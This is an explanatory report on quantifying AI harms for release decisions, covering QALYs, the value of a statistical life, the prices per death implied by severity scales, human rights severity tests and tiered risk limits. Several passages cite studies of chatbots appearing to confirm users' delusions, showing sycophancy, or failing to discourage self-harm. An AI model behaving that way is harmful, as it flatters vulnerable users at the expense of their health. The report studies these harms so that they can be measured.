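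Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) argues that small harms can add up to outweigh a large one only if each is serious enough by comparison. On this view, many lost legs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. This fits many people's intuitions, but someone has to decide how serious is serious enough.

The argument from risk is convincing only when the same people face both harms. If the 222 people died in an attack that criminals planned with the chatbot, and most of the victims had never used it, the users' willingness to take risks for their own comfort would be no justification. A developer should therefore record who bears each loss.

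It should also record how the loss is distributed, because an average of 0.01 could describe very different situations. On the English weights, the slightest problem that the EQ-5D can record lowers the score by 0.05, so no individual could show a loss of 0.01. The average might mean that one user in five has slight problems, or that one in fifty loses 0.5, which would put 200,000 people in serious distress. Both come to 10,000 QALYs, but the second is much more urgent, and on Voorhoeve's view it may be the only one that can be weighed against a death.

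Surveys can barely measure losses this small. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, asked 3,994 people to compare health states, and the mildest received a disability weight of 0.007. If the true average loss from the chatbot is somewhere between zero and 0.02, the total could be anywhere from zero to 20,000 QALYs.

### What QALYs add for AI

A death count misses some of the harm from the medication app in the earlier sections. The example below uses invented weights and durations to show what the harm might look like if 50 patients a year act on the app's wrong answers.

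| Outcome | Patients per year | QALYs lost by each | QALYs lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick for a day | 45 | 0.3 × 1/365 = 0.0008 | 0.04 |
| A week in hospital, then full recovery | 4 | 0.5 × 7/365 = 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Permanent injury | 0.5 | 0.2 × 20 years = 4 | 2 |
| Death | 0.5 | 0.8 × 20 years = 16 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | | About 10 |

The 49 patients who recover account for less than 1 per cent of the total, while permanent injuries account for a fifth. QALYs are therefore most useful where non-fatal harm lasts a long time.

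QALYs can also measure benefits. If the app helped 2,000 other patients to take their medicines properly, and each gained 0.01 in quality of life for a year, the total gain would be 20 QALYs. The app would then do more good than harm, even before any comparison with what patients would do without it. But the benefits go to different people from those who die, so the developer should report the 20 QALYs gained and the 10 lost, as well as the difference.

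QALYs may add most in rating psychological harm. If 1,000 chatbot users each had a delusional episode that lowered their quality-of-life score by 0.5 for three months, they would lose 125 QALYs, nearly as many as are lost in three deaths at age 30, but the death count would be zero. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists less obvious harms from chatbots, including compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people. *Risk of What* argues for including psychological harm in AI safety assessments, partly because concern about it led to new rules for social media.

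*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that appetites for risk may differ significantly depending on whether harm is measured in quality of life or lives lost. A developer should therefore choose the unit before it sees the results.

### No AI assessment to copy

No published AI risk assessment appears to give its results in QALYs or DALYs, so this part of the advice from Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley is largely untested. The closest is an estimate of illness and death from the air pollution that data centres cause. In *Health-Informed Computing*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) project that the health burden of US data centres could exceed $20 billion in 2028, with the worst-affected counties bearing about seven times the national average per household. Their estimate is in money, and it covers data centres in general and the power they use,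 so it does not measure any model's effects on its users.

Other fields offer better templates. *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact* applies disability weights to gambling problems, which resemble compulsive chatbot use in that most of the harm is not fatal and many people are affected only mildly. McDonald, Nijsten and colleagues (2018), in *Methodology for computing the burden of disease of adverse events following immunization*, adapted DALYs to the side effects of vaccines. An AI developer could follow the same logic:

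1. Estimate how much the product raises the risk of each illness or injury.
2. Multiply by the number of people who use it.
3. Multiply by how long the condition lasts and by its weight.
4. Add the years lost to deaths.

For vaccines, trials and health records can supply the first number. For chatbots, hardly anyone has measured it.

### Age and disability

QALYs give less weight to a death if the person was old or disabled. Someone who dies at 80 with ten years left at a weight of 0.8 loses 8 QALYs, so one death at 30 counts for more than five deaths at 80. Some people think this is right, because the 80-year-old has already had a long life. Whitehead and Ali report that most of the public wants to give extra weight to health gains for children. Others reply that old people value their remaining years just as much.

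The effect of disability is harder to defend. Suppose a group of disabled 30-year-olds has a quality weight of 0.6, so each of them would lose 30 QALYs by dying, while other people of the same age would lose 45. A fault that killed 100 of the disabled group would cause a loss of 3,000 QALYs, and a fault that killed 70 of the others would cause a loss of 3,150. A developer that ranked the faults by QALYs would fix the second one first, even though the first would kill 30 more people.

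American law restricts QALYs largely out of concern that they discount the value of life with a disability. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, because it thought the plan undervalued disabled people's lives. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, which mainly insures older people, to use cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage, and places a similar ban on the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services also barred organisations it funds from denying or limiting care by using any measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life.

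These rules concern health care, so they don't stop an AI developer from estimating harm in QALYs. The rules could still affect a hospital or insurer that used the estimates to decide who gets treatment.

Defenders of QALYs point out that the same weights make preventing and curing disability valuable. If life with a condition had a weight of 1, causing that condition would count as no harm. NICE partly offsets the problem by multiplying health gains for people with severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Another approach, the equal value life year, gives every year of added life the same value whatever the patient's health, and uses weights only for changes in quality of life.

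A developer can do something similar by giving everyone's lost years the same weight, such as 0.9. The 100 deaths in the example would then count as a loss of 4,500 QALYs and rank first. However, this method is inconsistent when the same person is disabled and later killed. If one fault lowered someone's weight from 0.9 to 0.6 for 50 years and another then killed them, the two losses would add up to as much as 60 QALYs, although killing them outright would have counted as only 45. This matters little in a risk assessment, because few people will suffer both harms.

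### Discounting

The usual reasons for discounting future health are that people prefer good things sooner and that economists discount costs. If an analyst discounted costs but not health, almost any health programme would look better if postponed. The objection is that a year of health in 2060 is worth as much to the person living it as a year of health in 2026. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* notes that researchers have disputed both discounting and age-weighting.

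Discounting makes early deaths count for less relative to small harms, because most of the years lost to an early death are far in the future, while the small harms happen now. The 10,000 QALYs lost by the anxious chatbot users equal 222 deaths without discounting but about 430 with it. Discounting also reduces the weight given to distant disasters. At 3 per cent, a loss of 1,000 QALYs a century from now counts as only 52 today.

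Discounting QALYs is easy to get wrong. Whitehead and Ali convert six QALYs spread over ten years into 4.4 at a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, but this treats all six as arriving after nine years. Discounting each year separately gives about 5. An assessor should show the undiscounted total first, then the discounted total with its rate.

### Weights from ordinary life

The people Rowen and colleagues interviewed imagined being ill while hospitals were working, shops were full and their relatives were alive. After a disaster, survivors may be hungry, bereaved and afraid of the next attack. The EQ-5D has a question about anxiety or depression but none about hunger or grief. QALYs also rest on the assumptions that two years in a health state are twice as bad as one, and that what came before makes no difference. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone living through a long emergency.

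Uncertainty about quality weights matters most when a disaster harms many more people than it kills. Suppose an attack on power grids killed a million people and lowered the quality of life of a billion others by 0.1 for five years. The survivors would lose 500 million QALYs, while the dead would lose at most about 45 million. More than nine-tenths of the total would depend on the 0.1 figure, which nobody has measured. The developer should give the survivors' loss as a separate range so readers can see how much it contributes to the total.

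Weights also differ between countries, and a general-purpose model may have users in nearly all of them. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in Cape Town whose disability weights differed significantly from the global ones. A developer can test whether these differences affect its ranking of risks by repeating the calculation with another country's weights. If the ranking changes, the weights are too uncertain to determine it.

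### How little is known about AI and health

The worst gap is in the evidence on how AI use affects people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. They often described delusions that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. But participants volunteered because they believed there had been harm, so the reports cannot show how common such harm is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, many of which discuss possible harms, test chatbots on invented cases or report correlations.

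Even a randomised experiment may leave the cause unclear. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises one such experiment, a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more.

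The evidence of benefits also has gaps. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people rated their happiness after either talking to a chatbot or writing a journal about the same topic. The comparison is sensible, but a rating taken just after a short conversation can't be converted into QALYs unless we know how long the effect lasts. According to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, more than 70 per cent of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment. Many of them would have no help at all without a chatbot, which makes a benefit more plausible. However, most of the earlier trials tested chatbots with scripted replies.

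With so many users, the total effect on health depends on effects per person that are too small for these studies to detect. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If each of them gained or lost 53 minutes of healthy life a year, the total would be 23,000 QALYs, about as many as are lost in 500 deaths at age 30. Nobody knows whether the true figure is a gain or a loss. A trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a difference of 0.01 in quality of life, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

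Developers could at least collect better data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) poses a useful question: when US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations a year does an AI system encourage them or fail to discourage them? Developers could estimate this number by sampling their own logs. To convert it to QALYs, they would also have to follow up with users, since a bad reply may or may not make someone ill.

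### Losses that are not losses of health

QALYs do not count losses of privacy, liberty or democracy unless those losses make people ill. A person whom the police secretly watch with AI may sleep well and feel no anxiety, and so lose no QALYs. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the harm of surveillance as a loss of control over one's life, fear of future misuse or a chilling effect on personal choices. The EQ-5D might capture some of the fear, but not the loss of control or the chilling effect.

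Some measures cover more than health. Wellbeing years (WELLBYs) include happiness and life satisfaction, but a contented population under a dictator would still score well. A report from Cal Poly, a Californian university, proposes measuring AI's effects on people's "capabilities", meaning what they are able to do and be, including their freedom to associate with others. This comes closer to capturing the harm from surveillance, but an assessor would still have to decide how much freedom is worth a year of health, and there is no established set of weights for that.

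### Choosing between deaths, life years and QALYs

Deaths are the best unit for disasters that would kill people of all ages, because the forecasts are too rough to justify a finer unit. A death at 30 loses less than six times as many quality-adjusted life years as a death at 80, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ by more than a hundredfold. Deaths are also the easiest unit to check afterwards and to compare with a legal limit.

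Life years are a suitable measure when two risks kill people of very different ages and non-fatal harm is minor or unknown. Calculating them requires only the victims' ages and a life table. Each year counts the same whether or not the person is disabled, though older people's deaths still count for less.

QALYs are worth the extra work when lasting injury or illness makes up much of the harm, or when a product also improves health, as a medication app might. The assessor needs evidence on how many people the product affects, how badly and for how long. Where that evidence is missing, as it is for most psychological effects of chatbots, the assessor can use a QALY figure to identify which unknowns matter most but should not base a release decision on it. The assessor should always report QALYs together with the number of deaths and the number of people who suffer each kind of lasting harm.

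## Comparing deaths with money, rights and other harms

A developer that has estimated deaths and QALYs may still have to choose between preventing fatal overdoses and preventing a large fraud. To compare them, it needs an exchange rate between deaths and money. Government departments face the same problem when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, and many use the value of a statistical life.

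### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in this group. The latest figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in effect since March 2026, is also $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

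Economists estimate the monetary value of preventing one death mainly from wages and surveys. Wage studies compare jobs that are similar except in how dangerous they are. If one job pays $1,000 a year more and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the value is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million. But workers may not know the risk, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people. Surveys ask people what they would pay for more safety. But many people find tiny probabilities hard to grasp, and when a risk reduction is ten times as large, they often offer much less than ten times as much.

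The department's first figure, from 1993, was $2.5 million, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Inflation alone would have raised that to less than $6 million by 2025. The rest of the increase reflects higher incomes and newer research, mostly on wages.

The $14.2 million figure describes small risks spread over many people, not what a person is worth. Someone facing certain death might pay everything they own to avoid it, and most people would not accept certain death for any sum. Multiplying the figure by 8 billion people prices human extinction at about $114,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the product does not measure what people would give up to survive.

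An assessor also has to decide whether every death gets the same value. Richer people can pay more for safety, so estimates of the value of a life are lower in poor countries. A developer that used each country's figure would count a death in Malawi as a small fraction of a death in Switzerland. A single value for everyone is easier to defend for a model with users all over the world. The assessor must also decide whether the value should vary with age. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult rate, but it returned to one value for all ages in February 2026 because of legal and fairness problems, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

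### The exchange rates implied by severity scales

If a severity level starts at either a certain number of deaths or a certain financial loss, dividing the loss by the deaths gives an implied price per death, even if nobody meant to set one. Wisakanto and colleagues set theirs deliberately, choosing the death tolls first and then translating them into equivalent amounts of other harms. Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that the entries in each row of their scale are equally bad.

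Official definitions of catastrophe also include both deaths and financial losses. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

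| Scale or definition | People | Money | Implied price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
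| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 4 as printed | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Roughly $100 million |

The $1 million at level 4 probably comes from the misprint in the table by Wisakanto and colleagues. The $0.8 million at level 6 may be deliberate, because at $10 million per death that level would start at $5,000 trillion, more than forty times the world's annual output.

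OpenAI's wording is loose enough that its implied price could be anywhere from about $22 million (9,000 people and $200 billion) to $450 million (2,000 people and $900 billion). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to comply with the law, has a second definition of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, so the first definition may soon change.

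According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the limits at 100 people or $1 billion, which implied $10 million per death. Legislators later cut the first limit to 50 people and kept the $1 billion, which raised the implied price to $20 million per death.

Legislators who set a legal limit of this kind may have wanted the law to cover both 50 deaths and a $1 billion loss without thinking the two are equally bad. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas the Department of Transportation values a serious injury at about a tenth of a death. It would therefore be wrong to divide $1 billion by 50 and call the result, $20 million, California's price for a life. By contrast, an assessor who ranks risks by their level on a severity scale does treat everything on the same level as equally severe.

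The scale by Saeri and colleagues has a much lower threshold for financial losses than for deaths. Its top level, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, but at $14.2 million per death, $100 billion equals only about 7,000 deaths. The $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimated for AI-assisted cybercrime would total about $340 billion over the five years of the expert study, which would count as "catastrophic" even if nobody died.

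### How the rate changes the ranking

Suppose a developer can address either cybercrime or deliberately caused epidemics, but not both, and takes the $67.9 billion a year as the added harm from cybercrime. For epidemics, Righetti estimated 2,000 deaths a year without capable AI and 14,000 with it, which puts the added harm at 12,000 deaths a year. Both figures are very rough but good enough to show how much the exchange rate between deaths and money matters.

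| Price per death | 12,000 deaths in money | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.2 billion | Cybercrime |
| $1 million | $12 billion | Cybercrime |
| $10 million | $120 billion | Epidemics |
| $14.2 million | $170 billion | Epidemics |
| $20 million | $240 billion | Epidemics |
| $100 million | $1,200 billion | Epidemics |

The two risks are equally severe if each death is valued at about $5.7 million ($67.9 billion ÷ 12,000). With the figures from Righetti's reviewers, the difference falls to 6,000 deaths and the break-even value rises to $11.3 million. Cybercrime would then rank first if a death is valued at $10 million and second if it is valued at $14.2 million.

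The break-even price is more useful than a converted total because a developer can report it without choosing a price for a life, and readers can compare it with the price they would choose. If the break-even price were $50,000 or $5 billion, hardly anyone would dispute the ranking. When it is close to the official figures, as it is here, the developer should not rank the risks by money until it has better estimates.

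Anterola and colleagues point out that the value of a statistical life could connect their estimates for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but they keep biological harm in casualties to avoid a "contestable conversion parameter". This is sensible if each kind of risk has its own limit. It doesn't help a developer that pays for safeguards against both from one budget, because dividing the budget already involves a trade-off between lives and money.

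### Harms without a price

Lost wages measure some of the harm from discrimination but leave out the unequal treatment itself. If a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their race, an economist can estimate the wages they lose. A tool that rejected as many qualified applicants at random would cost them the same wages, but most people think racial discrimination is worse.

Surveillance is hard to price because the value people put on privacy depends on how they are asked. Someone might pay only $5 a month to stop an app from tracking them but refuse $50 a month to let it begin. Asking what people would pay for privacy also assumes that they have no right to it. Surveillance can also affect people other than its target, since a journalist's sources may stop talking even if the journalist doesn't mind being watched.

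No market exists for democracy, and people cannot buy it individually. Losing it also makes other harms harder to correct, because voters can no longer remove a government that ignores discrimination or pollution. An estimate of lost economic output would not include this effect.

Economists put prices on environmental damage, for instance on a tonne of carbon dioxide, but their surveys can give strange results. In a well-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil (*Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, 1993). The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have been expressing concern about birds in general, so dividing their answers by the number of birds would give a meaningless price per bird.

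Severity scales compare other harms with deaths by putting them at the same level. Saeri and colleagues put a leak of identifiable data on up to a million people at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and the extinction of a species at the same level as mass casualties. Wisakanto and colleagues put one death at the same level as the loss of 1,000 acres of old-growth forest, or 300 people losing their work for a year or more. If a death is valued at $10 million, each lost job is valued at about $33,000. Few people would accept all of these comparisons, and no calculation can show which ones are right.

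Developers may also analyse a harm less if they have no unit to measure it in. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It says its approach to harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, is still at an early stage.

### Scale, scope and remedy

Human rights assessors rate severity without converting harm into money. The UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed, ask companies to judge the severity of an impact by three things:

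- Scale is how grave the harm is for each person. Torture is graver than a delayed benefit payment.
- Scope is how many people suffer it.
- Irremediability is how far it is impossible to restore people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

An impact can be severe on any one of these grounds. One wrongful imprisonment may be severe because of its scale, and a minor breach of privacy may be severe because it affects a whole country. If a company cannot address every impact at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The UN's guide to the principles adds that a low probability does not cancel out high severity, so a company should not simply multiply the two.

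The Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud shows what the test adds. The scope was large, though far smaller than that of many data leaks. The scale was high because families had to repay sums that ruined some of them. The government could return the money, but some children had spent years in care, which it could not undo. Neither a total in euros nor a death count would show this difference between harm that can be remedied and harm that cannot.

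The test has no rule for combining the three grounds. If one fault wrongly imprisons ten people for a month and another denies a million people a loan, the first has greater scale and the second greater scope, so two careful assessors could rank them differently. The test is better for finding the impacts that need attention than for ranking them exactly.

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has built a similar test into a method for AI called HUDERIA. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the method in November 2024. HUDERIA is voluntary and covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. It has four parts:

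1. Assessors study the system and its setting to find possible harms and decide whether a full assessment is necessary.
2. They consult people whom the system may affect.
3. They rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood.
4. They plan how to avoid or reduce the harms, and how to repair or compensate for those that remain.

Consulting the people affected can change a severity rating. The maker of a tool that scores video interviews might rate a wrong rejection as minor because applicants can apply elsewhere. People with speech impairments might point out that every large employer in their town uses the same tool, so one fault shuts them out of most jobs.

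HUDERIA works best when assessors know where and how people will use the system, but developers of general-purpose models often don't know this. They can apply the method to a few foreseeable uses, such as hiring and policing, and give the results to their customers, who can then assess their own settings.

### Four ways to combine unlike harms

Suppose a developer has found three faults in its model and can fix only one before release. The numbers in brackets are levels on the scale by Saeri and colleagues.

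| Fault | Deaths | Financial loss | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine doses | 5 (3) | $500,000 (2) | None (1) |
| Help with fraud | None (1) | $200 million (4) | None (1) |
| Biased hiring advice | None (1) | $10 million (3) | 200,000 applicants (3) |

**One option is to convert everything to one unit, here dollars.** The wrong doses cost $71.5 million at $14.2 million per death, and the fraud costs $200 million. The hiring fault costs $110 million if discrimination is priced at $500 per applicant, but $210 million at $1,000, which moves it above the fraud into first place. Conversion gives a complete ranking and makes every assumption visible, but here the top rank depends on an invented price for discrimination.

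**One method is to rank each fault by its worst category.** The fraud comes first because it has the highest level, 4, while the other two faults tie at 3. This method needs no prices or weights beyond those already built into the scale, and it keeps a terrible result in one category from being averaged away. But it ignores every other category, and it keeps the scale's exchange rates between harms, so a fraud of $101 million would outrank 99 deaths.

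**Weighting the categories** gives each harm a single score. If deaths get half the weight, discrimination 30 per cent and money 20 per cent, the wrong doses score 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.2. The hiring fault scores 2.0 and the fraud 1.6, so the wrong doses come first. With equal weights, the hiring fault comes first with 2.3, and the other two tie at 2.0. Weighted scores also have the usual defect of averaged level numbers. Vei and colleagues avoid numerical weights and only rank the groups that AI may harm by how severe the harm to each would be. This requires fewer judgements, but a ranking cannot show how many mild harms would outweigh a severe one.

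**A profile without a total** lists each harm in its own unit, as the table above does. No fault in the table is the worst in every column, which would put it first without any conversion between units, so someone has to choose which comes first and give a reason. The danger is that this person never states the trade-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with acceptable risk. Companies that don't state how much risk they will accept still set a level through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders find that level hard to scrutinise.

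Each of the three faults ranks as the most severe under at least one of these methods, so a developer should choose its method before seeing the rankings. Otherwise it could pick whichever method gives the answer it wants. A profile with break-even prices is usually the best option. In the example, the wrong doses outrank the fraud only if preventing a death is worth more than about $40 million. The hiring fault outranks the fraud only if treating one applicant unfairly does more than $950 of harm beyond the lost wages. People can debate these two figures without knowing risk modelling.

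Break-even prices do not suit harms that no gain should justify. If a government wanted to use the model to find and arrest peaceful critics, the developer should not calculate how much revenue would make up for it. The developer can rule out such uses in advance and exclude them from the comparison.

### Who bears the harm and who benefits

A total can hide a transfer from one group to another. Suppose the biased hiring tool saves employers $50 million a year in staff time and costs rejected applicants $10 million in wages. The net gain is $40 million, but the applicants receive none of it. Economists sometimes count such a change as an improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but the losers remain worse off unless the winners actually pay them.

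A $1,000 fraud also does more harm to a poor pensioner than to a millionaire. The UK Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), a guide to appraising public spending, includes a method for adjusting for income, in which a pound lost by someone on half the median income counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound lost by someone on the median. A developer rarely knows the victims' incomes, but it may know whether a scam is aimed at pensioners or at banks.

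Consent also matters. Patients who use a medication app accept some risk in return for its advice, if they have been told about the risk, but victims of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. The profile should therefore state who suffers each harm, whether they had a choice and who gains.

The developer usually gains from a release. The people most vulnerable to AI risks are not the ones most responsible for addressing them, which Saeri and colleagues call a form of moral hazard. Those who could reduce a risk have too little reason to do so because others bear the harm. This is also a reason not to let the developer alone set the monetary value of a death or a rights violation. The developer can use a government department's value for a death, and ask the people at risk which harms they find least acceptable.

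## Setting tiers and limits on acceptable risk

In the worked example, AI added 18.4 deaths a year from one kind of attack. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs an acceptance limit, the highest estimated risk that it or a regulator will accept. If the estimate is above the limit, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, or holds the model back.

Many industries use two limits, which create three risk tiers. If the risk is above the upper limit, the activity has to stop, whatever that costs. If it is below the lower limit, the operator has to do little more than check that nothing has changed. If it is between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. According to *Risk thresholds for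 frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the approach originated in a 1974 UK law.

Suppose the maker of the medication app could prevent 0.4 deaths a year by having pharmacists check risky answers. If the checks cost $8 million a year, each death prevented would cost $20 million. That is more than the official US value of $14.2 million but not grossly more, so the maker would probably have to pay. The maker would not have to pay if the checks cost $400 million a year, or $1 billion per death prevented. Some critics call the principle vague because it does not specify where between those sums the duty ends.

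### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and UK safety regulation

| Setting | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK workplaces | Death of a worker | Intolerable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| UK industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
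| US nuclear plants | Prompt death of someone living nearby | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US airliners | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US rocket launches | Expected casualties among the public | 0.0001 per launch |

The first two limits come from the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The American nuclear limit comes from a 1986 policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which wanted a plant to add no more than a thousandth to the risk of accidental death that people already faced. That risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Koessler and colleagues cite the other limits.

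The Federal Aviation Administration explained its one-in-a-billion figure in 1988. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. The agency wanted new designs to do no worse, so it allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. It then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, a number it admitted was arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them. This gave each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

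An AI developer could divide a total limit among its scenarios in the same way. If it compared each scenario with the full limit instead, every scenario could pass while the total was far too high. For rocket launches, the aviation agency once had separate limits of 0.00003 each for debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced them with a combined limit of 0.0001, which is close to their sum.

Two other features of these limits carry over well to AI. Most of the limits pair a harm with a frequency, and regulators often set separate limits for the risk to an individual and for accidents that kill many people. American oil and gas facilities must also meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, and an AI developer could similarly set stricter limits for a product that children use.

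The unit of exposure carries over less well to AI. A limit per flight-hour lets the total number of accidents rise with traffic. If a chatbot had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in each conversation and held 10 billion conversations a year, it would cause ten disasters a year on average. For large-scale harm, the limit should therefore cover everything the model does in a year. Location is another difference, because the American nuclear limit applies to people living within a mile of the plant, while an AI model can contribute to harm anywhere.

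A developer also cannot look up the right number. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for an individual, but Koessler and colleagues suspect they copied this figure from one another. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous goods in the UK to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations in Switzerland. Few regulators appear to have based their limits on costs and benefits.

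### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Companies that build the most advanced models rarely use limits like these. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise.

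Koessler and colleagues think compute, capability and estimated risk each have a use. Compute is easy to measure early, but it is a very poor guide to danger, so it should only pick out models that need a closer look. Capability is a better guide and testers can measure it, but it leaves out how many people want to do harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. A risk estimate includes these factors, but nobody can yet make one reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk limit, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

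Here is how that could work in the example from earlier sections, with an invented limit of 30 added deaths a year. With AI there are 24 attempts a year, and each success kills 200 people. Without AI there are 20 deaths a year. If p is the probability of success with AI,

24 × p × 200 − 20 = 30, so p = 50 ÷ 4,800 = about 1 per cent.

The developer then needs to know how capable a model must be to raise the success rate to 1 per cent. Suppose experts have estimated the success rate for attackers whose model can reliably do test tasks of increasing difficulty:

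| Hardest task the model can do | Probability of success | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Task 2 | 0.6% | 8.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.8% | 18.4 |
| Task 4 | 1.2% | 37.6 |
| Task 5 | 2% | 76 |

The model exceeds the limit somewhere between tasks 3 and 4, so a cautious developer would set its capability threshold at task 3. Safeguards for a model that can do task 4 must prevent at least a fifth of the 37.6 added deaths, because the limit of 30 is about 80 per cent of that number.

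Without a shared risk limit, a company might unknowingly accept a hundred times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons. A risk limit also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that lists particular safeguards may soon be out of date.

### Why the number should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to run more tests, some of them by outsiders, or tell its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

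Letting a company overrule its own risk limit is sensible while estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, but the company will be most tempted to do so when a release is worth the most money. A strict limit instead tempts companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step of a scenario to a different assessor, so that nobody can steer the overall estimate.

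They also answer the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to be responsible for them all. Existing law does not hold people responsible for every remote effect of their actions. A regulator could likewise limit the rule to harm that comes directly from using the model, especially large disasters for which no other company could be held responsible.

Some critics object to numerical limits in any industry. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. A one-in-100,000 chance of death may be acceptable for a vaccine that prevents a deadly disease but unacceptable for a toy, so no single number can be right for both. Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, writing about offshore oil in 2005, warned that fixed criteria encourage companies to aim for the limit instead of the best overall solution. The ALARP duty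 partly addresses this problem, because it requires an operator to keep looking for improvements after meeting the upper limit.

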